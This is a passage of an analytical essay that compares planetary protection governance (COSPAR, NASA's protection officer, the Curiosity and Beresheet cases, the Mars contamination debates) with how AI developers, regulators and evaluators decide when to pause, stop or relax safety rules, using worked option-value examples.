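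The delay to training is harder to judge. Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if its progress is unsatisfactory, but it needs to define "satisfactory", and METR has already questioned its methods for detecting misalignment. Better security is easier to test, for instance by having a skilled team try to steal the weights. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will want to know whether Anthropic met its higher standard or simply reached the planned date. The evaluators it has begun to admit have roughly the same access as employees and may be able to tell, but the public would have to rely on what those evaluators were free to publish.

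## Deciding who can authorise, refuse or stop

Anthropic set its own holds in November 2026 and can end them when it chooses. More people share such decisions in spaceflight. COSPAR writes the standard, a government is responsible for each mission, and an officer inside the space agency checks the work. In the United States, the White House must also approve experiments that might do large-scale harm on Earth. These people's power to refuse has depended on whom they worked for and how early they heard of a problem.

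### From COSPAR to the White House

COSPAR's planetary protection panel drafts changes to the policy, and the COSPAR Bureau, a group of nine led by COSPAR's president, approves them. In September 2026, after a year of consultation, the panel endorsed a new way for Mars missions to comply and sent it to the Bureau (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*).

COSPAR's planetary protection policy is voluntary, but *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as globally supported, and that support gives it some force. The National Academies complained in 2018 that COSPAR had changed its Mars rules after a meeting of 26 people, only two of whom represented NASA. NASA's human spaceflight staff had not reviewed the changes, and once COSPAR had adopted them, NASA would have found it hard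 to disagree.

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise their citizens' missions. A country where a spacecraft will land also takes part in the decision. Japan wanted its Hayabusa probe to land in the Australian desert with asteroid dust. The National Academies describe how Australia's environment department joined Japan in asking COSPAR to review the plan, and how Australia's biosecurity agency published a 38-page assessment for public comment before permitting the return. Unlike NASA's officials, these regulators were not also responsible for flying the mission.

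American presidents added a further check. A memorandum of April 1963 required the head of any federal agency planning a large experiment with possibly lasting environmental effects to notify the president's science adviser early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment. The adviser then made a recommendation to the president. A 1977 directive, NSC-25, extended this process. According to the National Academies, an agency must now submit an environmental impact statement and get approval from the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

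NSC-25 applies mainly to launches of nuclear power systems, but it also covers astronauts and samples returning from other worlds. The National Academies judged it out of date because it leaves out agencies that should now take part and does not explain clearly how review should work. The directive also leaves the decision to the United States. If an experiment might harm other countries, international bodies "may be consulted" but have no vote. Because the directive applies to federal agencies, a company planning an equally dangerous experiment would not need approval under it.

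### The planetary protection officer

NASA created the post of planetary quarantine officer in August 1963. Rummel and Coward (2022), in *From Contamination to Sterilization to Quarantine to Protection*, report that a 1969 NASA rule gave the officer power to arrest and quarantine anyone "extraterrestrially exposed" at the agency's Houston centre. They think the rule was probably unenforceable, and that it was the main reason NASA stopped using the word "quarantine". The officer, now called the planetary protection officer, tells a mission team its category, sets requirements and decides whether to approve the team's plans.

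NASA's planetary protection officer worked for years in the part of the agency that runs science missions. If the officer and a mission team disagreed, the official who settled the dispute was also responsible for the mission. The National Academies called this an "inherent conflict of interest". In November 2017 NASA moved the officer to its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, whose chief now has the final say.

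Mission managers had complaints too. The team building the Perseverance rover argued with the officer from about 2013 to 2016. The officer wanted the sample-handling hardware to be as clean as Viking had been after heating. The team wanted a contamination budget for the whole system, so that it could bake some parts and clean others by gentler methods. The officer's staff objected that the budget might leave out some sources of contamination, and that the team's airflow models could not be applied to organisms. NASA headquarters sided with the team, which expected to beat its limit on living organisms by a factor of more than 16,000. That margin leaves room for large errors, but it came partly from the models the officer's staff had objected to.

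The officer's position looks weaker in a dispute over Europa Clipper, a spacecraft built to fly past Jupiter's moon Europa many times. The officer sent the team requirements in letters, emails and conversations, without the usual review. One requirement was to assume that any living organism on Europa's surface would reach the ocean below, although the best estimate of the ice's age was millions of years. If the ice turns over once in 10 million years, and a given patch is equally likely to sink at any time, that patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sinking within 1,000 years, the period advisers had recommended. The assumption would then have overstated that step of the risk by a factor of 10,000.

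The National Academies wanted NASA's planetary protection officer to set goals, leave the methods to engineers and have outside experts review new requirements. But NASA had abolished the officer's advisory committee in late 2017, at about the time it moved the office. The officer gained distance from mission managers but lost a source of independent scientific support, which the office needed because it seldom had more than two permanent staff.

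The move also left the officer answerable to NASA's administrator. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 order in which Jared Isaacman set a new baseline limit on contamination risk for NASA's missions. He asked the officer to recommend further changes by December and to work with COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines". One of his stated aims was to explore faster. Somebody accountable has to weigh safety against exploration, and the administrator is a reasonable choice. But the officer can restrain a project manager only under rules that the administrator can rewrite.

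### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA launched the Curiosity rover towards Mars in November 2011. The approved plan was to keep three drill bits in a sterile box until after landing, when the rover's arm would take them out one at a time. Before launch, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill so that the rover would have a usable bit even if the loading mechanism broke (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The decision made engineering sense, but they made it without asking the planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley.

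Conley learned of the change "very late in the game", according to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*. By then it was too late to restore the original arrangement. NASA moved the mission from Category IVc to IVa, which barred Curiosity from landing anywhere likely to support life. Scientists and project officials had concluded that Gale Crater, its landing site, had no ice within reach of the drill. Conley thought the result was acceptable "in this case".

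The change of category limited where the rover could go, and this limit replaced the protection that sterile drill bits would have given. But if Curiosity found ice or brine nearby, the rules would also keep it away from some of the most scientifically interesting material on the planet.

Conley was in a poor position to insist on anything stricter. Curiosity was already two years late and $900 million over budget, and good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. A refusal might have delayed the mission another two years. She had asked for something much less disruptive, a call before anyone opened the box.

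In 2013 NASA commissioned a study of what had gone wrong. The study partly blamed the planetary protection side, finding that the requirements were not clear or verifiable enough and some documents were ambiguous. The long dispute over Perseverance began the same year. An AI safety team could end up in Conley's position if engineers gave a model new tools after the team had approved it and didn't tell the team until a week before release.

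### Beresheet's tardigrades

Beresheet, a lunar lander operated by the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. It carried a small archive of human knowledge from an American group, the Arch Mission Foundation. In August the foundation's head, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive the vacuum of space. Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon* reports that there were thousands of them and mentions samples of human DNA.

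Spivack had added them a few weeks before he was due to deliver the archive. The Space Review reports that he told neither SpaceIL nor Israel Aerospace Industries, which built the lander. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* quotes his explanation: "Space agencies don't like last-minute changes."

Beresheet flew on an American commercial rocket, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to review what it carried. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* explains that the applicant sends the FAA a description of the payload, its owners, any hazardous materials and what it will do in space. The FAA consults other agencies, which may include NASA, and approves the payload unless something raises a concern. The applicant must report later changes. The process relies on applicants giving full and accurate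 information in good faith.

Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here* reports that SpaceIL declared its hazardous materials and its plans to land, send back pictures and measure magnetism. SpaceIL could not declare the tardigrades because it did not know about them. The FAA carries out a planetary protection review, but it had no reason to ask about tardigrades.

Federal law punishes people who knowingly conceal important facts from the government. The company holding the launch licence is also responsible for the accuracy of the whole application, so one supplier's secret can create legal trouble for everyone else. The Space Review objected that anyone who hides a cargo like the tardigrades takes the decision away from the regulators. It did not claim that the tardigrades broke COSPAR's rules, and TechSpot reported that technically they did not.

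A more open example came eight years earlier, when the Planetary Society, a private American group, put a sealed capsule of living microbes on Phobos-Grunt, a Russian probe bound for a moon of Mars. The planetary protection officers of NASA and the European Space Agency met Russian officials twice before launch, examined the trajectory and the reliability of the hardware, and agreed in writing that the plan was consistent with COSPAR's guidelines. Some scientists and lawyers still thought the plan violated them, and were able to object while there was still time to remove the capsule. The probe never left Earth orbit, so nobody found out whether the capsule would have stayed sealed.

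NASA has since stopped treating biological payloads on lunar missions as a compliance problem. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) explain in *Office of Planetary Protection Update* that the period of biological exploration for the Moon is over and that Earth organisms cannot multiply there. This is reasonable for the Moon, but it does nothing to detect hidden cargo on a flight to Mars, where living organisms could matter a great deal.

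### Private missions to Mars

The law is weakest for a private flight that brings samples back to Earth. As of 2018, the FAA could license an American company's launch and its return to Earth, but had no authority over what the spacecraft did in between. It was also unclear whether the FAA could review a company's plans for containing returned samples. A bill that passed the House of Representatives that April would have told the government not to presume that every treaty obligation applied to private companies. The Senate had not acted on it when the National Academies reported.

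Other countries have left similar gaps. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen, in *Planetary Protection*, write that states have not written regulations that apply COSPAR's policy to private missions. NASA anticipated the problem and set up a review board partly because of growing commercial interest in Mars, according to *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020).

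In June 2026, NASA announced a public-private partnership for Mars science (NASA, 2026). Benardini's office has written a quick-start guide for companies and small teams planning cheap Mars orbiters or flybys. The guide should help those who want to comply. NASA can set conditions for its partners, but a company that flew without NASA's help would have less reason to read the guide.

### Who can stop an AI deployment

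Governments have more power over AI developers than is sometimes supposed, but most of it applies only once a model is on the market.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Cancel training, restrict staff use, withdraw a model from its own servers | It judges its own case and cannot recall published weights |
| European Commission | Evaluate a general-purpose model, demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer | Its powers centre on models placed on the EU market |
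| US federal government | Investigate developers and, as in June 2026, take models off the market | Developers need no general licence to train or release a model |
| California | Require published safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines | It has no power under this law to approve or refuse a release |
| Outside evaluators | Test models, examine evidence and publish criticism | They depend on the developer for access |

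The Commission's position resembles Australia's in the Hayabusa case. The Commission cannot stop an American company from training a model, but it can refuse the model entry to the European market, and under the EU AI Act it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But a refusal protects Europe only from harms that depend on European sales. If the model caused a catastrophe while its developer was using it internally in California, it could still harm Europeans.

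California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers some internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This would give officials information they might not otherwise get, but not the power to veto internal use.

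Federal agencies are using powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify*. That authority is well suited to a company that has misled its customers, but poorly suited to one that describes a dangerous training run honestly and then carries it out.

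Outside evaluators have the least formal power. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's critical review. Like the Apollo regulators, evaluators can withhold their approval, but this works only if the developer cares about their opinion.

### Amodei's proposals

In a November essay, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would strengthen several of these checks. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

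Outside evaluators who tested a system just before release would be in Conley's position with Curiosity, with an expensive project held up until they answered. Evaluators who worked inside the company could raise problems while they were still easy to fix. They might also notice things that no one had declared, which the FAA, working from a letter, could not do with Beresheet. To be effective, they would need access to internal deployments as well as finished products, and a way to report concerns without the company being able to block the reports.

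A power to stop training would let officials intervene earliest, but they would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Their best evidence would be the behaviour of its predecessor and the developer's forecast of what more computing power would add. They would sometimes block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Blocking a harmless model would be easier to correct, because the government could lift the block later.

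David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. One version of this worry is that compliance would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If it cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $100 million would lose a fifth of its revenue. Congress could avoid much of this problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. It is harder to see the waiting period as a way to shut out small competitors, because a company without a frontier model would not have to wait.

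The other version of Sacks's objection is that the regulator comes to depend on the industry. Planetary protection supports this concern. NASA had a veto on the committee that oversaw its lunar quarantine, and for years its science managers settled disputes about their own missions. AI companies could gain similar influence if they chose the evaluators, paid them or supplied most of the officials who understood the technology. The objection is therefore a good reason to prevent companies from controlling appointments and funding. Leaving the decisions with developers would give them even more influence than a captured regulator would.

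### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

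COSPAR's policy is also voluntary, so the lack of legal force does not necessarily make the Paris Call useless. But COSPAR gave agencies numbers and procedures that outsiders could compare with what a mission had done. Under the Paris Call, a developer could decide that outside testing was not "appropriate" for a particular model and still claim to have kept its promise. The signatures missing from the Paris Call are an even larger difference. COSPAR based almost all of its substantive guidelines on NASA's own policies, so the country that flew the most planetary missions was already committed to them.

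### What depended on having few launchers

A small group of state agencies could run planetary protection largely through personal contact. Two officers could fly to Moscow to discuss one probe, and years passed between missions that raised new questions. It would be much harder to govern AI models this way, because developers update them often and customers adapt them for their own purposes.

NASA could also put pressure on other agencies because they needed its help. For example, it reviewed Hayabusa's category because it was providing communications and navigation. Governments might have similar leverage over AI through advanced chips and large data centres. They could require a safety review before a company used enough computing power to train a frontier model. This would do less to control people who already had a finished model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing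 power than training one.

States could supervise space missions because it was hard to reach space unnoticed. Even Beresheet, a private lander, needed a rocket and a government's permission to launch, so officials knew about the mission, though not about the tardigrades on board. A company needs no comparable permit to use a new AI model internally, and outsiders may not learn that the model exists.

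Other parts of the system would work with any number of launchers. A safety officer can report to someone who is not responsible for the product. A developer can require its engineers to ask before they depart from an approved plan, and its suppliers to declare what they have added. Few enough companies can train frontier models that a government can still place inspectors in every one under its jurisdiction. But when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can become a launcher, and the inspectors have no authority over them.

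## Deciding when to wait and when to relax the rules

An official who can stop an irreversible act can usually postpone it instead. Postponing is worthwhile if people will learn in the meantime whether the act is safe. But delay also has drawbacks, which can continue long after people have stopped learning anything.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the economics of this choice for a tract of wild land that people could develop now or later but never restore. Someone who expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to develop it than someone who ignores that prospect, even if neither minds taking risks. Economists call the extra value of keeping the land its "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

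Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of 100. After the first period, everyone will know whether the danger is real, even if nobody has acted.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 100) | 0 |
| Wait, then act only if it is safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 10 − (0.2 × 100) | −10 |
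| Never act | No benefit and no loss | 0 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the loss completely. If waiting yields no new information, the best choice in the second period is not to act. Not acting is worth 0, the same as acting at once, so waiting no longer has an advantage.

Most real tests fall between these extremes. If tests during the first period revealed a real danger nine times in ten and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 6.2. If they revealed it only half the time, waiting and then trusting a clean result would be worth −1, slightly worse than never acting.

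People who wait forgo the benefit of acting during the first period. If the benefit is a new medicine, this loss includes the patients who die in that period. If the action brought 15 in each period instead of 10, acting now would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 12. Someone who had already decided to wait would still gain 12 from learning, but the net advantage of waiting would be only 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists have used "option value" for both quantities, which makes it easy to overstate the case for delay. With a benefit of 17 or more in each period, acting now would be better.

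### Learning without the fatal trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mainly through trial and error. If people may not try anything until it is proven safe, they lose the experience that would have taught them how to make it safe. His argument is strong where people can survive their errors. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), studied how American regulators handled hazards such as nuclear reactors, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering, where some errors might be too large to survive. They recommended starting with strict precautions, testing for the danger deliberately, and adjusting the precautions as the results came in.

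Planetary protection has mostly started with strict rules and relaxed them as scientists learned more. NASA sterilised both Viking landers, and in 1992, after Viking had found the soil hostile to life, its advisers recommended dropping that requirement for most later landers. The National Academies described a clear trend in which the more scientists learned about Mars, the less microbial growth they expected there.

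Researchers gathered some of the evidence without landing anything on Mars. Orbiters can map ice, although they might crash. Martian meteorites show that rock travels between planets. *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* (Fairén, Parro and colleagues, 2017) also cites two studies in cold places on Earth. In the first, researchers drove across the Arctic to rehearse a road trip on Mars. They sampled the snow around their vehicles and found that few microbes, if any, had spread to it from the vehicles. In the second, researchers found that microbes could barely survive in the soil of a high Antarctic valley, even though the wind keeps bringing in new ones. Mars is colder and drier than that valley, and gets far more radiation.

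Both studies are good evidence about open ground on Mars, but weaker evidence about a wet, salty pocket below it. In the laboratory, bacteria from Siberia have grown in cold, thin air without oxygen, but researchers gave them a nutrient-rich broth that Martian soil could not provide. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* cites a review that found most experiments had combined no more than two or three Martian conditions. In December 2025, COSPAR (2025) still listed gaps in what scientists know about how Mars kills microbes and how contamination would travel there.

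A precursor mission can also spoil what it studies. The 1992 advisers warned against looking for life at any site where an unsterilised spacecraft had already landed.

### The argument over Mars

Some scientists think the precautions have outlived their purpose. In *The overprotection of Mars*, Fairén and Schulze-Makuch (2013) argued that costly sterilisation was hindering a more ambitious search for life. In *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), an article about the dispute, Fairén argued that nobody needs to clean spacecraft if Earth life cannot thrive on Mars. If it can, he reasoned, it is probably there already, after four billion years of meteorites and four decades of imperfectly cleaned probes. In either case, he saw no permanent loss that careful cleaning could still prevent. His one exception was missions looking for life, which might otherwise detect their own microbes.

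Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and John Rummel, who chaired COSPAR's panel, published a reply saying that scientists were already continually reviewing the rules, and that the expense was a problem only "if the objectives aren't worth the cost". Rummel added that the two critics had not explained what astrobiology would gain from putting Earth organisms into the regions of Mars where they could grow.

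The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that Earth life could grow in a few places that no meteorite or spacecraft has reached. Fairén's own later work makes this more plausible. In 2017 he and his colleagues argued that any Earth microbes still alive on Mars would be in or around spacecraft wrecks, and that contamination must be very limited. If so, most of the planet is still clean and worth protecting.

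In their 2017 paper, Fairén and colleagues also made a better argument, about timing. The rules kept rovers out of special regions, where Earth organisms might multiply, unless the rovers were extremely clean. NASA had barred Curiosity from sampling nearby dark streaks that might have contained salty water, and Europe's ExoMars rover was not allowed to look for life in the places where it was most likely to be. Space agencies and companies were planning to send people in the 2030s, who would bring microbes. Fairén and colleagues wanted robots to explore the special regions before people arrived, even if this meant relaxing the rules. Delay is valuable only if people use it to learn, and Fairén and colleagues thought the precautions were preventing that.

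In a reply that David summarises, Rummel and Conley doubted that special regions were the best places to look for life, and thought that a dirty robot could spread contamination as easily as a crew. They noted that an instrument on Curiosity had already detected enough contamination from Earth to swamp a possible Martian signal. Fairén and his colleagues answered that a robot carries only the microbes it left with, which die off, whereas a crew's life-support system keeps microbes alive. They are right about this difference, but a special region is by definition a place where the robot's few survivors might multiply.

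Biologists had recently discovered whole new branches of life on Earth, and the two sides drew opposite lessons from this. Fairén and his colleagues took it as proof that genetic sequencing can place an unfamiliar organism on the tree of life, so scientists could recognise a Martian one. Rummel and Conley took it as a warning that even a very strange sequence might come from Earth. Their caution seems justified, especially at a site that a dirty rover has visited.

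If cleaning is affordable, nobody has to choose between protecting special regions and exploring them. Fairén noted that Viking had spent more than a tenth of its budget on planetary protection, and told *Scientific American* that the rules "could easily double" the cost of a mission looking for life. The European Space Agency's 2026 estimates were much lower, at up to about 5 percent for the ExoMars rover and under 1 percent for an orbiter, according to *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (Blizovsky 2026), an article on an Israeli science site. However, that rover is not clean enough for a special region, so Viking is a better guide to the cost of going there. Even Viking's figure may be too low, because some engineers think building modern electronics to survive its heat treatment would be extraordinarily expensive.

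The National Academies' 2021 advice agreed only in part with what Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Fairén had proposed in 2017, though Schulze-Makuch later wrote in *Smithsonian Magazine* that it matched their proposal. The Academies would relax the limits for dry ground far from caves and ice, whereas the 2017 paper proposed relaxing them in special regions, where the Academies were most cautious.

### Crews who cannot be sterilised

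Astronauts cannot be sterilized by heating them to 112 degrees C for a day. Fairén and his colleagues put the number of cells and bacteria in a human body at roughly 70 trillion. Some of the microbes would escape through leaks and waste, and the wind might carry them into special regions. The 1978 estimate for surface soil gave each organism a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing. At those odds, a mission could release only a million organisms before the chance of contamination exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000.

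COSPAR maintains that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for crewed missions, though the detailed guidelines may differ. It also accepts that a crew cannot do everything inside closed systems. These two positions will be very hard to reconcile unless further research shows that almost nothing a crew releases could grow.

In 2019 a NASA-appointed board chaired by the planetary scientist Alan Stern tried to find a practical answer. His briefing, *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report*, describes an assessment that lasted from July to September. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines* notes that four of the board's 11 members came from industry, including SpaceX and Blue Origin. The board concluded that crews would inevitably take far more microbes to Mars than robots had, and probably could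 not meet the existing rules for returning to Earth. It suggested setting aside some zones for astrobiology and others for people, and asked NASA to consider counting the journey home as quarantine.

Zones would work only if microbes stayed inside them, and COSPAR still lists microbial transport as a knowledge gap. The journey home would last months, much longer than Apollo's 21-day quarantine, so it should reveal most infections that make people ill quickly. It would be a poor test for an organism that was harmless to astronauts but dangerous to crops.

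NASA issued two interim directives in July 2020. SpaceNews reports that the first removed planetary protection requirements for crewed missions to most of the Moon, except the polar regions and the Apollo sites. The second, *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020), covered crews on Mars and set no limits. In it, NASA promised to develop guidelines using experience from the International Space Station and the Artemis lunar missions, and to decide whether to study the organic material near a landing site before people arrived. The directive was due to expire in July 2023, and SpaceNews later described the protocols for people on Mars as "still not clearly defined".

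Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society to campaign for human exploration, sees little reason for delay. In *The Case for Mars* he made the same argument about adaptation to hosts that had reassured the 1997 committee on Mars samples, comparing Martian microbes to tree diseases, which people do not catch. Fairén and his colleagues are more cautious and would keep the rules for returning material to Earth.

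They and Rummel and Conley disagree on other points, but they all agree that before a crew lands, scientists should find out whether it is likely to meet Martian organisms. NASA could make that search a condition of the first landing, so that the wait would be for the answer to a specific question.

### Evidence and ambition

Space agencies have had both scientific and practical reasons for changing their rules.

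| Change | Direction | Evidence | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 advice on Mars landers | Looser | Viking's findings and lower estimates of growth | A need for more data from Mars |
| New lunar rules, 2020 and 2021 | Looser | Most of the Moon reveals little about the origin of life | Crewed and commercial missions |
| COSPAR's rules for icy worlds, 2026 | Tighter | Signs that more of these worlds could support life | Confusion over the old provisional class |
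| NASA's new baseline, 2026 | Probably looser for many landers | Decades of data, still under review | Faster exploration and preparation for crews |

One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether a different finding would have led to a different rule. COSPAR's work on icy worlds passes this test, because the evidence made its rules stricter. NASA's motives in 2020 were more mixed. SlashGear reports that its administrator, Jim Bridenstine, wanted regulations "synchronized with our capabilities and plans". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines* describes NASA as anxious to move ahead of COSPAR's slower process. COSPAR relaxed its lunar rules the following April but kept the whole Moon in Category II. NASA's mixed motives did not make its lunar change a mistake, since microbes cannot multiply on the Moon.

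NASA's 2026 directive is harder to defend. In the text that Cowing reproduces, Jared Isaacman, the current administrator, ordered an immediate return to what he called the original limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission. Isaacman is right that this figure came from what heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. But in 1964 COSPAR applied it to the chance that a lander carried even one living organism, whereas Isaacman applies it to the chance that Earth life reaches another world, survives and multiplies. If each organism on a lander had a 1 in a million chance of surviving and multiplying, the 1964 limit would allow an average of 0.0001 living organisms per lander, and the new limit would allow 100.

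Taking the chance of growth into account makes sense, but scientists have never been able to estimate it reliably. In August NASA announced an outside team to re-examine the risk using six decades of data on Mars (Cowing, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, 2026). Blizovsky reports that the team planned to work until November, so NASA changed its baseline before the team had finished. Isaacman does intend to lower the limit later, and missions looking for life must still meet the existing requirements.

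COSPAR's panel endorsed the same figure for Mars at the end of September. The panel would let a team either follow the current cleanliness rules or calculate that the chance of contamination is at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. Cowing says this option adds to the existing approach rather than replacing it. Ten missions at that limit would use up the 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination that COSPAR once allowed for the entire exploration of Mars.

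### How AI developers have revised their frameworks

Since 2025, AI developers have both tightened and loosened the frameworks they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks most closely. In September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and did not add meaningfully to the overall risk.

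Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not show they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought that some of the strongest safeguards were impossible for any company to provide alone, and cited a RAND report which found that security against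 the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the further argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement.

Anthropic has replaced the commitment with safety goals that it does not treat as binding, which it publishes along with recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Outsiders can therefore now see more of the company's reasoning, but they can no longer hold it to the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

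In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments it had made. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. A developer should be able to correct a bad rule, and nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would work. But competition was foreseeable, so if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on what its rivals did, it could have said so at the time.

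The reasons Anthropic gave also differ from those behind the 1992 advice on Mars. Scientists relaxed the Mars rules because they had evidence that contamination was less likely than they had feared. Anthropic found that danger was harder to measure than it had expected, which is a reason to change the tests but not to believe that its models are safe. However, it continued to apply stronger safeguards when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

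As the laboratory trial shows, a pause is of little use if it ends before the study does. Anthropic's later 14-day wait, for example, would be far too short for a long biological trial. Developers could design studies that finish sooner, or start them on earlier models so that the methods are ready when a new model arrives.

### Rivals who do not wait

The example at the start of this section assumed that nobody else would act during the wait. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to act in the first period, and that both developers would expose the world to the same danger. The expected loss of 20 then occurs whatever the first developer does. Acting now is still worth 0, but waiting is worth −10, because the developer gives up the first period's benefit without preventing the loss. If the rival is not certain to act, waiting is still better as long as the chance that it will act is below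 about 44 percent.

This is the strongest version of the argument for keeping up with competitors. It applies fairly well to Mars, because if one country's microbes have already spread across the planet, another country's can do little further harm. But two developers' AI models may be dangerous for different reasons, so the argument applies less well to AI.

Suppose each developer's model has an independent 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, which can happen only once. If both act, the chance of catastrophe rises to 36 percent, and acting now is worth 20 − 36, or −16, to the first developer. If it waits and acts only if its own model proves safe, its expected benefit is 8 and its expected loss from the rival's model is 20, for a total of −12. Waiting is now better even though the rival is certain to go ahead. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since developers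 use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

Developers can also influence one another, which these calculations leave out. A company that pauses may fall behind less careful rivals, but if it discovers a danger during the pause and publishes the evidence, those rivals may stop too, or governments may force them to.
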